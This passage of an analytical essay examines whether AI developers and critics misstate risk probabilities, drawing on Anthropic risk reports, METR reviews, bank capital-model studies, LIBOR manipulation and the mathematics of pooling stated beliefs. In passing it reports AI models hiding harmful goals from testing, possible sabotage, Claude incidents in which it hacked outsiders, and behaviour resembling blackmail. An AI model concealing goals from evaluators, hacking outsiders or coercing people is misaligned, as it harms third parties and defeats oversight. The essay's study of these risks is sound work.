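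Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) uses more elaborate reasoning. It breaks the expected harm from misalignment into factors and argues for the size of most of them in words. For hidden harmful goals that affect a model's behaviour generally, it offers four arguments, which it grades "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "unlikely", and concludes "very unlikely". Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail together. The arguments from earlier models and from testing could fail together, because both assume that models can't easily conceal what they are doing. In the running example, the advocate who believes 10% would come down to 0.4% after two independent all-clears from the test that is right five times in six. If the second all-clear only repeats the first, the advocate stays at the 2.2% reached after the first.

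Anthropic's rating has also moved. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from misaligned autonomous actions at "very low, but not fully negligible", and the February report used almost the same words. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August the company raised its estimate for misalignment to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, but did not slow development broadly. Outsiders cannot tell how much weight Anthropic gave the incidents. If "very low" meant 1% and "low" meant 5%, it treated them as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 5, but the words could stand for other figures. The scaling policy also does not name a rating at which the company must stop.

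A rating can also be wrong because it is based on incorrect facts. In February, Anthropic listed filters that block dangerous requests among its protections against chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* cites the August report for the finding that contractors had these 133 million chats without the filters over eleven months.

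### Who judges and who checks

Anthropic's experts draft each risk report and colleagues criticise it. Under the scaling policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to respond. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees oversee the company's mission, receive the report afterwards. They have to approve it only when the company relies heavily on the argument that rivals would impose much of the risk anyway. The company with most to lose from a restriction therefore both reports the risk and decides what to do about it.

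The policy requires outside review only if a report on a model that can automate AI research is so heavily redacted that the public cannot assess its conclusions. The trust can also request a review. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Showing the unredacted report to at least 200 employees may do more for honesty, because executives who published a rating they did not believe would run a considerable risk of exposure.

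METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed part of the February report although neither condition had been met. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. But METR (2026) found the published evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on that evidence alone. Much of the criticism concerned a survey of how people at Anthropic used the model. METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion because of its own later tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

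METR reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. Reviews like these can show where the evidence doesn't support a rating, but a reviewer who reads only the company's account has little chance of discovering that its authors privately believed something else.

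### Ruling out, leaving out and asking for less

The phrase "cannot rule out" also implies a probability threshold. If ruling out danger means putting its probability below 5%, then before any test the two developers and the assessor in the running example can rule it out, but the two advocates cannot. If the threshold is 0.5%, none of the five can rule it out before a test, but the two developers can after an all-clear.

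Companies also take different precautions when they find it hard to rule out a dangerous capability. In August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level in cybersecurity. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. In February, Anthropic (2026) determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage. Both companies took precautions, but each decided how much doubt called for them.

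A developer can also state a prior by deciding which threats to study. A threat that nobody assesses adds nothing to the estimated risk, as if its probability were zero. For instance, OpenAI's 2025 framework no longer tracks persuasion, although the first version did. There may be good reasons for such a choice, since a company can't study everything, and Anthropic at least argued in August that its list of threats is sufficient. But an outsider who thinks the omitted threat is the most likely one has no stated probability to dispute.

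The prior also affects how much evidence a developer requires of itself. In the first section's calculation, a lower prior reduced the number of clean prompts needed before release, and a prior of 1% reduced it to zero. Anthropic's policy has a similar rule without numbers. When sabotage by an AI system is "merely plausible", the case for safety may be fairly simple and rest mainly on what the system cannot do, but more evidence is needed as the risk becomes harder to rule out. This is reasonable if the first judgement of the risk is right, but the developer makes that judgement before the stricter tests that could correct it.

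### What people say in public

People state probabilities much more freely when no rule depends on them. In October 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at "somewhere between 10 and 25 percent". In September 2025 he gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". Elon Musk of xAI said in March 2024 that the chance of AI ending humanity was "about 10% or 20% or something like that". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind declined to give a figure in July 2025, but called the risk "definitely non-zero" and probably "non-negligible".

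Researchers and critics hold a wider range of views. In December 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who left Google in 2023, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years at 10% to 20%. In October 2024, Yann LeCun, then at Meta, dismissed the idea that AI poses an existential threat as "complete B.S." Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

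These people are not all answering the same question. On one day in April 2023, the researcher Paul Christiano gave 22% for an AI takeover and 46% for humanity having somehow "irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of building powerful AI. Either figure could be quoted as his estimate of the danger.

None of the figures is a prior for a particular system, either. Amodei can believe that AI in general carries a 25% risk and that the risk from his company's current models is low, since the 25% includes future models and other companies' models. Believing both would also be convenient for him. A regulator can therefore learn little from the published figures about whether a developer understates the danger of its own product.

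### Why would the head of a laboratory state a high number?

The events of 2026 are stronger evidence than the interviews against the idea that developers always play down danger. In September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and that Musk wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

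AI company leaders who warn of danger may mean what they say. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He had no AI product to promote then, although he was soon raising money for a laboratory whose purpose was to make AI safe. Sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than words. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays Amodei's reply to Nathan Calvin, who had criticised Anthropic's response to the leak of a bill it had drafted. Amodei points to the company's support for SB 53, its aggressive filtering of biological questions and its delay in releasing Mythos, among other things. He grants that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each. Mowshowitz accepts that the choices were expensive but thinks that other considerations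 forced several of them.

Others see the warnings as marketing, since a product that could end civilisation must be powerful. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that Anthropic warned of existential threats and still raised more than $81 billion when it went public on 19 November 2026, at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. (The Center for AI Safety, which publishes their newsletter, led a public statement against Anthropic's conduct the day before, so they are not neutral observers.) The sale shows that the warnings did not put investors off, but not that they attracted any, because Anthropic also had fast-growing revenue.

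A company may also want regulation that hurts its rivals more than itself, like the developer described in the previous section. Companies comply more easily with legislation modeled on their own frameworks. Anthropic's draft bill would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules that, on Calvin's reading, would have made it very hard for the government to block a system. That fits a company that wants rules that suit it. But Anthropic had supported SB 53, a state law that binds it, and Mowshowitz found its draft bill stronger in some ways than the rival bill it was based on.

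The call for a slower pace is equally ambiguous. Anthropic justifies its current policy by arguing that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. A developer that sincerely believed this would call for a joint slowdown and keep building in the meantime, but so would one that wanted to look responsible without falling behind competitors.

A company selling shares has reason to disclose every serious risk, because investors can sue over what it left out. TRT Haber's *Biyolojik silahlardan şantaja*, a Turkish news report, describes about 100 pages of risks in Anthropic's filing, from biological weapons to models that behave in ways resembling blackmail. The company warned that such incidents could bring lawsuits, regulatory scrutiny or damage to its reputation whether or not they caused real harm. Fear of liability explains long lists of dangers better than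 it explains a 25% figure in an interview, since a list needs no probabilities. It would also lead a company to be more open about the risks of AI in general than about those of a system it has already released, because a high estimate for that system could later be used against the company in court.

### What would count as evidence of exaggeration?

Any of these motives can lead someone to state the same probability in public. Telling the motives apart requires comparing the answers one person gives when the answer has consequences and when it doesn't, as described at the end of the first section.

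In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the survey that the first section drew on, 2,778 researchers answered anonymously. Their median probability of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control was 5%, and between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least 10%. The heads of laboratories thus give higher probabilities than the typical researcher, though plenty of researchers with no audience to impress agree with them. However, these are different people answering different questions. No published study seems to have collected the same probability from the same AI experts both anonymously and under their names.

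Stated probabilities can also enter decisions as forecasts that somebody will score. In the 2022 tournament, specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. The two groups had similar records on the near-term questions, but those records cannot show whether either group deliberately skewed its long-range forecasts, which nobody has been able to score.

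Private documents and departing staff could reveal more. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in 2026 and said publicly that AI companies were not nearly careful enough. But in the passages that *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes, he does not accuse OpenAI of publishing lower risk estimates than its staff believed. Mowshowitz, who wrote the post, thinks the report on Astra was alarming enough for anyone who read it properly.

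The closest thing to a comparison between high and low stakes comes from Anthropic's letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. In a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz relays, Calvin writes that the company told legislators the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of its tests, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. The company had raised its misalignment rating in its August risk report because of cybersecurity incidents. If Calvin is right, Anthropic gave a more reassuring account to people who could restrict it than it gave in its own assessment. This would be consistent with exaggeration, but the two documents addressed different questions, and different staff may have written them in good faith.

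## Have people misstated risk where rules relied on their reports?

Bank regulation allows a comparison that is missing for AI. Banks have stated many thousands of probabilities that a borrower will fail to repay a loan, and only some of those probabilities had consequences for the bank. In 2007 the international rules known as Basel II began to let large banks use their own models to estimate the probability that a borrower would default within a year. The higher the estimate, the more of the loan the bank had to fund with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when loans go bad. Banks mostly prefer to use borrowed money, so they benefited from low estimates.

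### Two estimates for the same borrower

German supervisors approved the banks' models one loan portfolio at a time, over several years. While a portfolio waited for approval, the bank already reported default probabilities for it, but a fixed formula set the required capital. In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) used this delay to compare two banks' estimates for the same firm, when one bank's estimate affected its required capital and the other's did not yet. Honest estimates should have been about equal on average, but those that affected capital were 22–29% lower. For a typical loan, that reduced the required capital by 12.5–17.5%.

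The lower estimates were also less accurate. The data cover 45 banks from 2008 to 2012. For loans where the estimates affected capital requirements, the average estimate was 1.8%, but between 2.1% and 3.0% of the loans defaulted each year. For the other loans, the average estimate was 2.6%, and between 1.9% and 2.6% defaulted each year. Behn and colleagues calculate that if capital requirements had depended on actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion, or 76% more, for the unsecured part of the loans under the new rules.

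Most of the missing capital belonged to the loans that looked safest. In the group with the lowest estimates, the average was 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. That is a gap of less than half a percentage point, but in odds it is a factor of about nine, close to the misstatement that turned a developer's 2% into 0.2% in the first section. (Part of the gap could be honest, since any group chosen for its low estimates will include loans that banks rated too low by accident.)

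Several details suggest that the banks knew they were understating risk. Loans under the new rules carried higher interest rates, 8.8% on average against 7.9%, so the banks seem to have charged for a risk that their models left out. Banks short of capital gave lower risk estimates for the same firm than banks with plenty. Estimates for existing loans, where a supervisor might have noticed a drop, didn't fall when a portfolio won approval. The understatement was worse on loans made after the reform. Behn and colleagues think that staff may have left out unfavourable information that required judgement, such as doubts about a firm's managers.

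They do not accuse the banks of fraud, and they cannot exclude a more innocent explanation. If several banks compete to lend to a firm, the one whose model gives the lowest estimate of the firm's risk will tend to make the loan. Its estimates will then be too low for the loans it makes, even if it never deliberately lowers one.

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared the default probabilities that 15 large banks reported to American regulators for loans that several of them had funded jointly. They measured how far each bank's estimate was from the group's median. One bank averaged 25% below the median and another 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower probabilities, by up to one percentage point compared with high-capital banks. For a typical loan, a one-point difference could change the risk-weighted value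 used to set required capital by a third.

The pattern held when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself at different times, so a lasting tendency of low-capital banks to worry less about risk would not explain it. It was weaker for borrowers listed on a stock exchange, for which outsiders could check more information.

Required capital rises steeply with the risk estimate when the estimate is low, and more slowly when it is high. Behn and colleagues therefore expect the most understatement on safe loans, where a small change in the estimate saves the most capital, and they find it there. Plosser and Santos draw the opposite prediction from the same rule. They expect more understatement on risky loans, where a bank has to change the estimate further to save the same amount, and they also find what they expect. Both can be right, because one study measures understatement as a proportion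 and the other in percentage points. But because a motive to save capital could explain either result, neither result is much evidence of that motive. The comparison between estimates that affected required capital and estimates that did not is much better evidence.

### Penalties for failed forecasts

The Basel rules specified a penalty for a poor model of trading losses, though not for a poor loan model. For its trading business, a bank reports a "value at risk", the loss it expects to exceed on only one day in a hundred. Its required capital is a multiple of this figure. Supervisors then backtest the figure by counting the days on which the bank lost more than it had reported. The multiplier stays at 3 for up to four such breaches in a year, then rises to reach 4 at ten.

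This leaves banks a lot of room to understate their risk. An honest bank should expect 2.5 breaches in a year of 250 trading days. A bank that understates its risk so that breaches are twice as likely should expect five, but if the days are independent, it will still have four or fewer in about 44% of years. The honest bank has an 11% chance of five or more.

*The strategic under-reporting of bank risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) studied 497 quarterly records from large American, European and Canadian banks between 2002 and 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 breaches a quarter, slightly fewer than the 0.63 that accurate reports would produce, but the average rose from 0.09 before the financial crisis to 1.52 in 2007–2009. Because a crisis also causes breaches at banks that report honestly, the study controlled for shocks common to all banks in a quarter and for lasting differences between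 banks. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter, more than twice the overall average.

The penalty seems to have affected behaviour. Banks just over the limit of four breaches had almost five times as many breaches in the following quarter as banks just under it. A bank that has crossed the limit already faces closer supervision, so it has less to lose from understating its risk again. A bad model could also produce repeated breaches, but the link between low capital and breaches remained when Begley and colleagues accounted for earlier breaches.

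Delay weakens the penalty further. A bank that needs capital urgently may prefer to understate its risk now and pay later, when capital might be cheaper, so a penalty of fixed size deters least when the bank has the most to gain from understating. The penalty can also fall on banks that were honest but unlucky. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m* reports that the Federal Reserve made JP Morgan hold billions more in capital after new American tariffs shook the markets in spring 2025. A bank's model could easily have failed in those weeks even if the bank had reported its risk honestly.

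### A limit on what a low estimate can save

Regulators responded to doubts about banks' models by restricting the models. As A&O Shearman's *Prudential Regulation In 2026* (2026) explains, the final Basel III standards, agreed in 2017, limit some inputs to the loan models and strengthen an "output floor". Once fully in force, the floor prevents a bank's models from reducing its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure that standard formulas give.

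If the standard formulas require 100 units of capital, the floor is 72.5. A bank whose honest estimate is 90 can still gain by understating its risk, but it can't lower its requirement below 72.5. The floor therefore limits the gain from a lie even if nobody detects it. It also makes the safest banks hold more capital than their risk calls for, since a bank whose honest estimate is 60 must still hold 72.5.

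Banks that can no longer save much by understating their risk can still try to change the rules, and they have had reason to fight the output floor. Walker (2025), in *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor*, puts the average increase in EU banks' risk charges at 8% by 2033. According to Wilkes (2026), in *Europe’s next chore*, the United States' rejection of the floor has left the EU with difficult decisions. Walker's *Rewriting the output floor* (2026) compares options for reform, including one that would make temporary relief permanent. In the United States, Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* describes proposals to abolish the largest banks' internal-model calculation, use a single standardised approach, and lower overall capital.

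Behn and colleagues doubt that supervisors could solve the problem by running the models themselves, because banks would adapt to those too. In a later review, *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (2025), they favour simpler measures such as a leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets and ignores estimates of risk. Banks can't lower this requirement by understating risk, but they need as much capital for a safe loan as for a risky one of the same size.

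### LIBOR and the trimmed mean

The London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, was an interest rate used in financial contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Each working day, a panel of large banks reported the rates at which they thought they could borrow from other banks. LIBOR was a trimmed mean of these rates, calculated by discarding the highest quarter and the lowest quarter and averaging the rest. The banks themselves held contracts whose value depended on LIBOR.

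Trimming kept an extreme answer from having more effect than a moderately false one, but it did not prevent manipulation, as an example with 16 banks shows. If their honest answers run from 5.00% to 5.15% in steps of 0.01, the middle eight average 5.075%. If the bank that honestly believes 5.11% states 4.90% instead, the rule discards the 4.90%, but the middle group loses 5.11% and gains the previously discarded 5.03%. The average falls to 5.065%, which would save someone paying LIBOR on contracts worth $100 billion $2.5 million over three months. If the banks at 5.09% and 5.10% also state 4.90%, the average falls to 5.045%. Even the bank at 5.15%, whose honest answer would have been discarded, can lower the average by stating a low one.

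In 2012 Barclays agreed to pay British and American authorities about $450 million. The British regulator had found that traders made at least 173 requests for particular figures to the staff who submitted the bank's dollar rates. Barclays had also understated its rates during the financial crisis, because a high published rate made a bank look weak. Other banks on the panel had the same worry, and discarding the highest and lowest submissions doesn't prevent distortion if the banks in the middle are understating too. Nobody recorded what the banks would have submitted honestly, so there is no agreed figure for the total distortion.

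Punishing individuals proved difficult. In 2022 an American appeals court overturned the convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders because prosecutors had failed to prove that the bank couldn't have borrowed at the rates it stated. In 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed the conviction of Tom Hayes, the best-known LIBOR trader, because the trial judge had not properly let the jury decide whether the submissions were genuine opinions. When several answers are defensible, someone can choose the most profitable one without clearly lying. The good-faith exception in California's AI law may raise the same problem.

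A British government review in 2012 recommended tying banks' LIBOR submissions to real transactions, but banks were making too few of the relevant loans. Regulators eventually replaced LIBOR with rates such as SOFR in the United States, which are calculated from actual overnight lending instead of banks' estimates. The last panel for dollar LIBOR closed in 2023.

### Cost forecasts for public works

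A government deciding whether to build a railway or bridge usually relies on a cost forecast from people who want to build it. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared the forecast at the time of the decision with the final cost for 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Nearly nine in ten cost more than forecast. The average overrun was 28% after adjusting for inflation. It was about 45% for rail and 20% for roads.

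Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that the forecasters, or those who employed them, were lying. They argued that honest errors would fall on both sides of the true cost and shrink with experience, but these were mostly underestimates and had not shrunk in seventy years. The weakest step in their argument is rejecting optimism as the main cause because professionals should have learned from so many overruns. People who plan a project tend to concentrate on its details and neglect how similar projects turned out, and forecasters who move on before the final cost is known may learn little from it. In a later paper with Garbuio and Lovallo, *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2009), Flyvbjerg treated both optimism and deception as causes.

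Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, showed that overruns can arise without either. Suppose many projects would each cost 100, honest forecasts are equally likely to be 80 or 120, and a government builds only those with a forecast below 100. Every project it builds will then cost 25% more than forecast, even though the forecasts for all the projects were right on average. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, objected that projects often change after the early forecast, so the final cost is for a different project from the one forecast.

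In the 1980s, the planning scholar Martin Wachs also reported direct testimony from forecasters, who described pressure to revise their numbers until a project looked worthwhile. So some forecasters did misstate costs on purpose, but the size of the average overrun doesn't show how many. Since 2003, the British Treasury has told planners to add a margin for optimism based on past projects. This corrects for the average overrun whatever its cause, but a forecaster who expects the margin can lower the forecast further to offset it.

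### Have advocates and agencies overstated danger?

The evidence for overstatement is much thinner and mostly consists of single episodes. In the late 1950s, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range missiles within a few years. The Air Force, which wanted money for its own missiles and bombers, tended to give higher figures than the Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds. After satellites had photographed much of the country, a September 1961 estimate put the number of launchers at 10 to 25. The services' estimates differed in line with their financial interests, but all of them knew very little, and an analyst who feared a surprise attack could sincerely have assumed the worst.

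In 2007 UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV and AIDS, reduced its estimate of the number of people living with HIV from 39.5 million to 33.2 million. The figure for India fell by more than half. James Chin, an epidemiologist who had worked on such estimates at the World Health Organization, had accused the programme of keeping its numbers high to attract support. UNAIDS attributed most of the reduction to better surveys. New household surveys had replaced data from clinics that overrepresented people at risk, and this improvement could explain the whole reduction.

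Neither case compares estimates that brought in money with estimates of the same thing that did not, as the German study does for capital. The lack of such a comparison does not show that advocates are more honest than banks. Researchers can study banks' estimates because banks must file them and borrowers visibly default, while advocates rarely have to file a probability with anyone.

### How far do these cases apply to AI?

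The German data contained 66,045 lending relationships in 2008 alone, and supervisors still missed the understatement. A regulator of AI would have far fewer outcomes. Suppose a developer states a 1% probability of danger for every system it builds and the true figure is 2%. If the cases were independent and the regulator eventually learned whether each system was dangerous, it would need about 590 systems, on average, to get evidence favoring 2% over 1% by a factor of ten. A regulator would hope to see no catastrophes at all, so backtesting can work for frequent, minor failures but provides little evidence about a prior for catastrophe.

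Plosser and Santos's method can be used without knowing outcomes. A regulator could ask several developers and assessors about the risk of the same system, as the American authorities ask several banks about the same loan, and check whether a developer's estimates fall relative to the others' when it has more to gain from a release. Honest priors differ so widely that a single low estimate would not show misstatement, but such a fall could, provided that the developer had not also learned something new about the system.

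The same selection problem applies fully to AI systems. Suppose each system in a group has a 6% probability of being dangerous, and honest developers are equally likely to estimate 3% or 9%. A rule that allows release only when the estimate is below 5% would release only the systems estimated at 3%, which are twice as likely to be dangerous as their developers stated. Even a long record of underestimated danger among released systems would therefore not show that anyone had lied.

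An AI regulator could also set a floor on stated priors, with the same drawback as in banking. If the rule treated every prior below 2% as 2%, the developer in the running example who believes 2% could no longer escape restriction after a warning by stating 1%. But a developer who honestly believes 1%, and whose system the rule would otherwise release after the same warning, would also face restriction. Bank regulators can base their floor on decades of defaults, but an AI regulator would have no such record. Developers and advocates would have the same reasons to exaggerate when the regulator asked them what the floor should be.

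## What happens when reports are averaged or the median is taken?

A decision-maker who asks several people for a prior has to combine their answers into one number before comparing it with the danger threshold. The simplest method is a plain average of the stated probabilities, which statisticians call a linear pool. For the five honest priors in the running example (1%, 2%, 4%, 10% and 20%), the linear pool is 7.4%. The decision-maker could also convert each probability to odds, average the logarithms of the odds, and convert the result back. This log-odds pool gives about 4.5%. The median, or middle report, is the assessor's 4%.

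With a danger threshold of 5%, the linear pool leads to restriction and the other two rules lead to release, so the choice of rule determines the decision even if nobody lies. An argument for the linear pool is that its 7.4% would be the probability of danger if exactly one of the five people were right and each was equally likely to be that person. An argument for the log-odds pool is that it gives the same result whether the decision-maker combines the reports before or after a test. After a warning from the test that is right five times in six, it gives 19% either way, while the linear pool gives 28.5% if the decision-maker averages the priors first and 24.5% if each reporter updates first. The main argument for the median is that it is much harder to manipulate.

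### One false report

Suppose the developer who believes 1% reports one in a million instead, or the advocate who believes 20% reports 99.9999%, while the other four report honestly. The table also includes the trimmed mean, the kind of average that LIBOR used. Here it drops the highest and lowest reports and averages the other three.

| Rule | All honest | Developer lies | Advocate lies |
|---|---|---|---|
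| Linear pool | 7.4% | 7.2% | 23.4% |
| Log-odds pool | 4.5% | 0.7% | 49.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Median | 4% | 4% | 4% |

Each report has a weight of one fifth in the linear pool. A developer who believes 1% can lower their report by only one percentage point, which lowers the pool by 0.2 points, while an advocate who believes 20% can raise theirs by 80 points, which raises the pool by 16. When a danger is rare, honest reports are all near the bottom of the scale, so people who exaggerate upwards can move the pool much further than people who exaggerate downwards. No developer can change the verdict here, because the advocates' honest reports would keep the average at 6% even if both developers and the assessor reported zero.

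Odds have no such floor. Under the log-odds pool, a tenfold change in any one person's odds multiplies or divides the pooled odds by the fifth root of ten, about 1.6. The advocate's lie has the larger effect in the table only because it is a larger lie. It multiplies the advocate's odds by about four million, while the developer's lie divides the developer's odds by about ten thousand. The advocate could decide the verdict with a much smaller lie, since stating 30% would be enough to raise the pool above 5%.

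In a log-odds pool of five people, one developer would have to divide their own odds by 5 to the power of 5, or 3,125, to cancel a warning with a likelihood ratio of 5. A developer whose real estimate was 1% could do this just by stating about one in 300,000. A report of exactly zero would make the pooled probability zero, unless someone else reported exactly 100%, in which case the pool would be undefined.

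The trimmed mean can be manipulated in the same way as LIBOR, although in the table it looks as safe as the median. The advocate who believes the probability is 10% can raise the trimmed mean to 8.7% by reporting 100%.

### When everybody responds to everybody else

Once one person exaggerates, the others have a reason to respond. The first section described how, in Chambers and colleagues' model, two people who believe 45% and 55% end up stating 0% and 100%. In the model, a group divides its wealth between preparing for an event and preparing for its absence. The share it devotes to the event equals the pooled probability $q$. If a person believes $p$, their expected payoff is

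$$p \ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q),$$

which is highest when $q = p$. Everybody therefore wants the pooled number to equal their own belief. With two people and a linear pool, a person who believes $p$ and expects the other to state $r$ should state $2p - r$, or the nearest possible number if that is below 0% or above 100%.

If a developer believes the probability is 2% and an advocate believes it is 20%, their honest reports average 11%. The advocate can raise the average to 20% by reporting 38%. The developer would have to report minus 34% to bring it back down to 2%, so the developer reports zero. The advocate then reports 40%, which returns the average to 20%. Neither can gain by changing their report again, because the advocate has the average they wanted and the developer cannot go below zero.

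Chambers and colleagues prove that with two people the equilibrium average is always the median of the two beliefs and 50%. With $n$ people it is

$$q^* = \operatorname{median}\left(p_1,\ldots,p_n,\ \frac{1}{n},\frac{2}{n},\ldots,\frac{n-1}{n}\right).$$

The fixed points $1/n$, $2/n$ and so on act like extra voters whose answers never change. They arise because reports can't go below zero or above 100%. If one person states 100% and everybody else states zero, the average is $1/n$. If two people state 100%, it is $2/n$. Chambers and colleagues show that the equilibrium average equals the price in a betting market where bettors have equal amounts to bet and care only about expected winnings. Bettors who think the price of "dangerous" is too low bet everything on it, and those who think it is too high bet everything on "safe".

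For a rare danger and a small panel, the formula gives the highest belief on the panel. It takes the median of $2n-1$ numbers, which is the $n$th from the bottom. If nobody's belief exceeds $1/n$, all $n$ beliefs are at or below the fixed points, so the $n$th number from the bottom is the highest belief. In the running example, the fixed points are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the highest belief is 20%. The average therefore settles at 20%, with the most worried advocate stating 100% and the other four stating zero.

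The advocate who believes 10% is among those stating zero. This advocate wants the system restricted but thinks 20% is too high, so they push the average in the same direction as the developers. A decision-maker who saw only the reports could not tell that this person was worried at all. A lone dissenter can also set the average when the rest of the panel agrees. If four people believed 2% and one believed 15%, the four would state zero, the dissenter would state 75%, and the average would be 15%.

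One person has less influence in a larger panel. Suppose 10 people out of 100 believe the probability is 20% and the rest believe it is 4% or less. The ten report 100%, the others report zero, and the average is 10%. In general, the average settles where it equals the share of the panel that thinks it should be higher. If a fifth of the panel believes 20%, as in the running example, the average is 20% again.

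How far this applies to AI depends on three assumptions. The decision has to vary smoothly with the pooled probability, as it might if a regulator used that probability to set a safety budget. Everyone has to want the same outcomes and differ only in their beliefs, and they have to know what the others believe. If the most worried advocate expected honest reports from the other four, they would think stating 83% was enough to bring the average to 20%. But if the others stated zero, the average would be only 16.6%.

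The payoff formula matters less. *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems. A Laboratory Experiment* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) cites a proof by Renault and Trannoy that the same pattern arises when people want the average as close as possible to their own ideal. If those ideals all differ, at most one person ends up reporting anything other than an extreme.

With more than two possible outcomes, exaggeration can leave everybody worse off. Suppose one person thinks a system will cause either no harm or moderate harm, with a 50% chance of each, and another thinks it will cause either moderate or severe harm, also with a 50% chance of each. In Chambers and colleagues' equilibrium, the pooled probability of each outcome is one third, but both people would prefer 50% for moderate harm and 25% for each of the others.

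### Yes-or-no verdicts

If the decision is only whether to restrict or release, each panelist just needs the average to fall on the side of the threshold they want. Suppose the threshold is 5%. In a panel of $n$ people, one report of 100% and zeros from everybody else give an average of $1/n$, which is at least 5% whenever $n$ is 20 or less. A single advocate can therefore force restriction in a panel of up to 20 people, even if everybody else is certain that the system is safe. In a panel of 100, five advocates are needed. A linear pool with a 5% threshold thus works like a vote in which one twentieth of the panel is enough to restrict.

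The number of people needed to get the system restricted depends on the evidence. After a warning from the test in the running example, the prior needed for restriction falls to about 1%, so one report of 100% is enough in a panel of up to 96, even if everyone else reports zero. After an all-clear, the required prior rises to about 21%. If everyone else on a panel of five reported zero, one advocate of restriction could raise the average to only 20%, which is just too low, but two could raise it to 40% and get the system restricted.

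### Would limits on the reports help?

A decision-maker might try to contain exaggeration by refusing extreme numbers. Rausser and colleagues, whose example of a board scoring a project appeared in the second section, studied what such limits do. In their model, each person knows one part of the truth, and everybody agrees that the decision should depend on the average of all the parts. But each also has a known bias $k$ and wants the result to be higher or lower than the true average by that amount. Without limits on the reports, person $r$ should distort their report by

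$$\lambda_r = n k_r - \sum_{i \neq r} \mathbb{E}[\text{distortion by } i].$$

The term $n k_r$ is ordinary exaggeration, and the rest is counter-exaggeration. Each report makes up only one $n$th of the average, so a person has to move their report by $n$ points to move the average by one.

Suppose one person wants the average to be 1 point too high and another wants it to be 1 point too low. The first will keep adjusting their report until the two distortions add up to 2, while the second will keep adjusting theirs until they add up to minus 2. They can't both succeed, so each keeps exaggerating more until at least one reaches the end of the scale. Rausser and colleagues prove that if reports have no limits, no equilibrium exists in which people follow definite strategies. If reports do have limits, everyone except at most one person will sometimes report at a limit.

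Tighter limits do not make the average more accurate, though. In the symmetric version of the model, where each biased person has a counterpart with the opposite bias, narrowing the scale changes nobody's payoff as long as it still covers every value that could be true, because people exaggerate less by exactly the amount the scale has shrunk. If the decision-maker narrows it further, so that some possible true values no longer fit, everybody does worse. Information is lost when people with different knowledge give the same extreme answer, and a narrower scale does not prevent that.

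In the model, one reason the most worried person does so well under averaging is that when a scale has a limit at only one end, the person who most wants to move the average away from that limit does best. Probabilities have limits at both 0% and 100%, but if honest beliefs are around 5%, the upper limit is so far away that it rarely restricts anyone's report.

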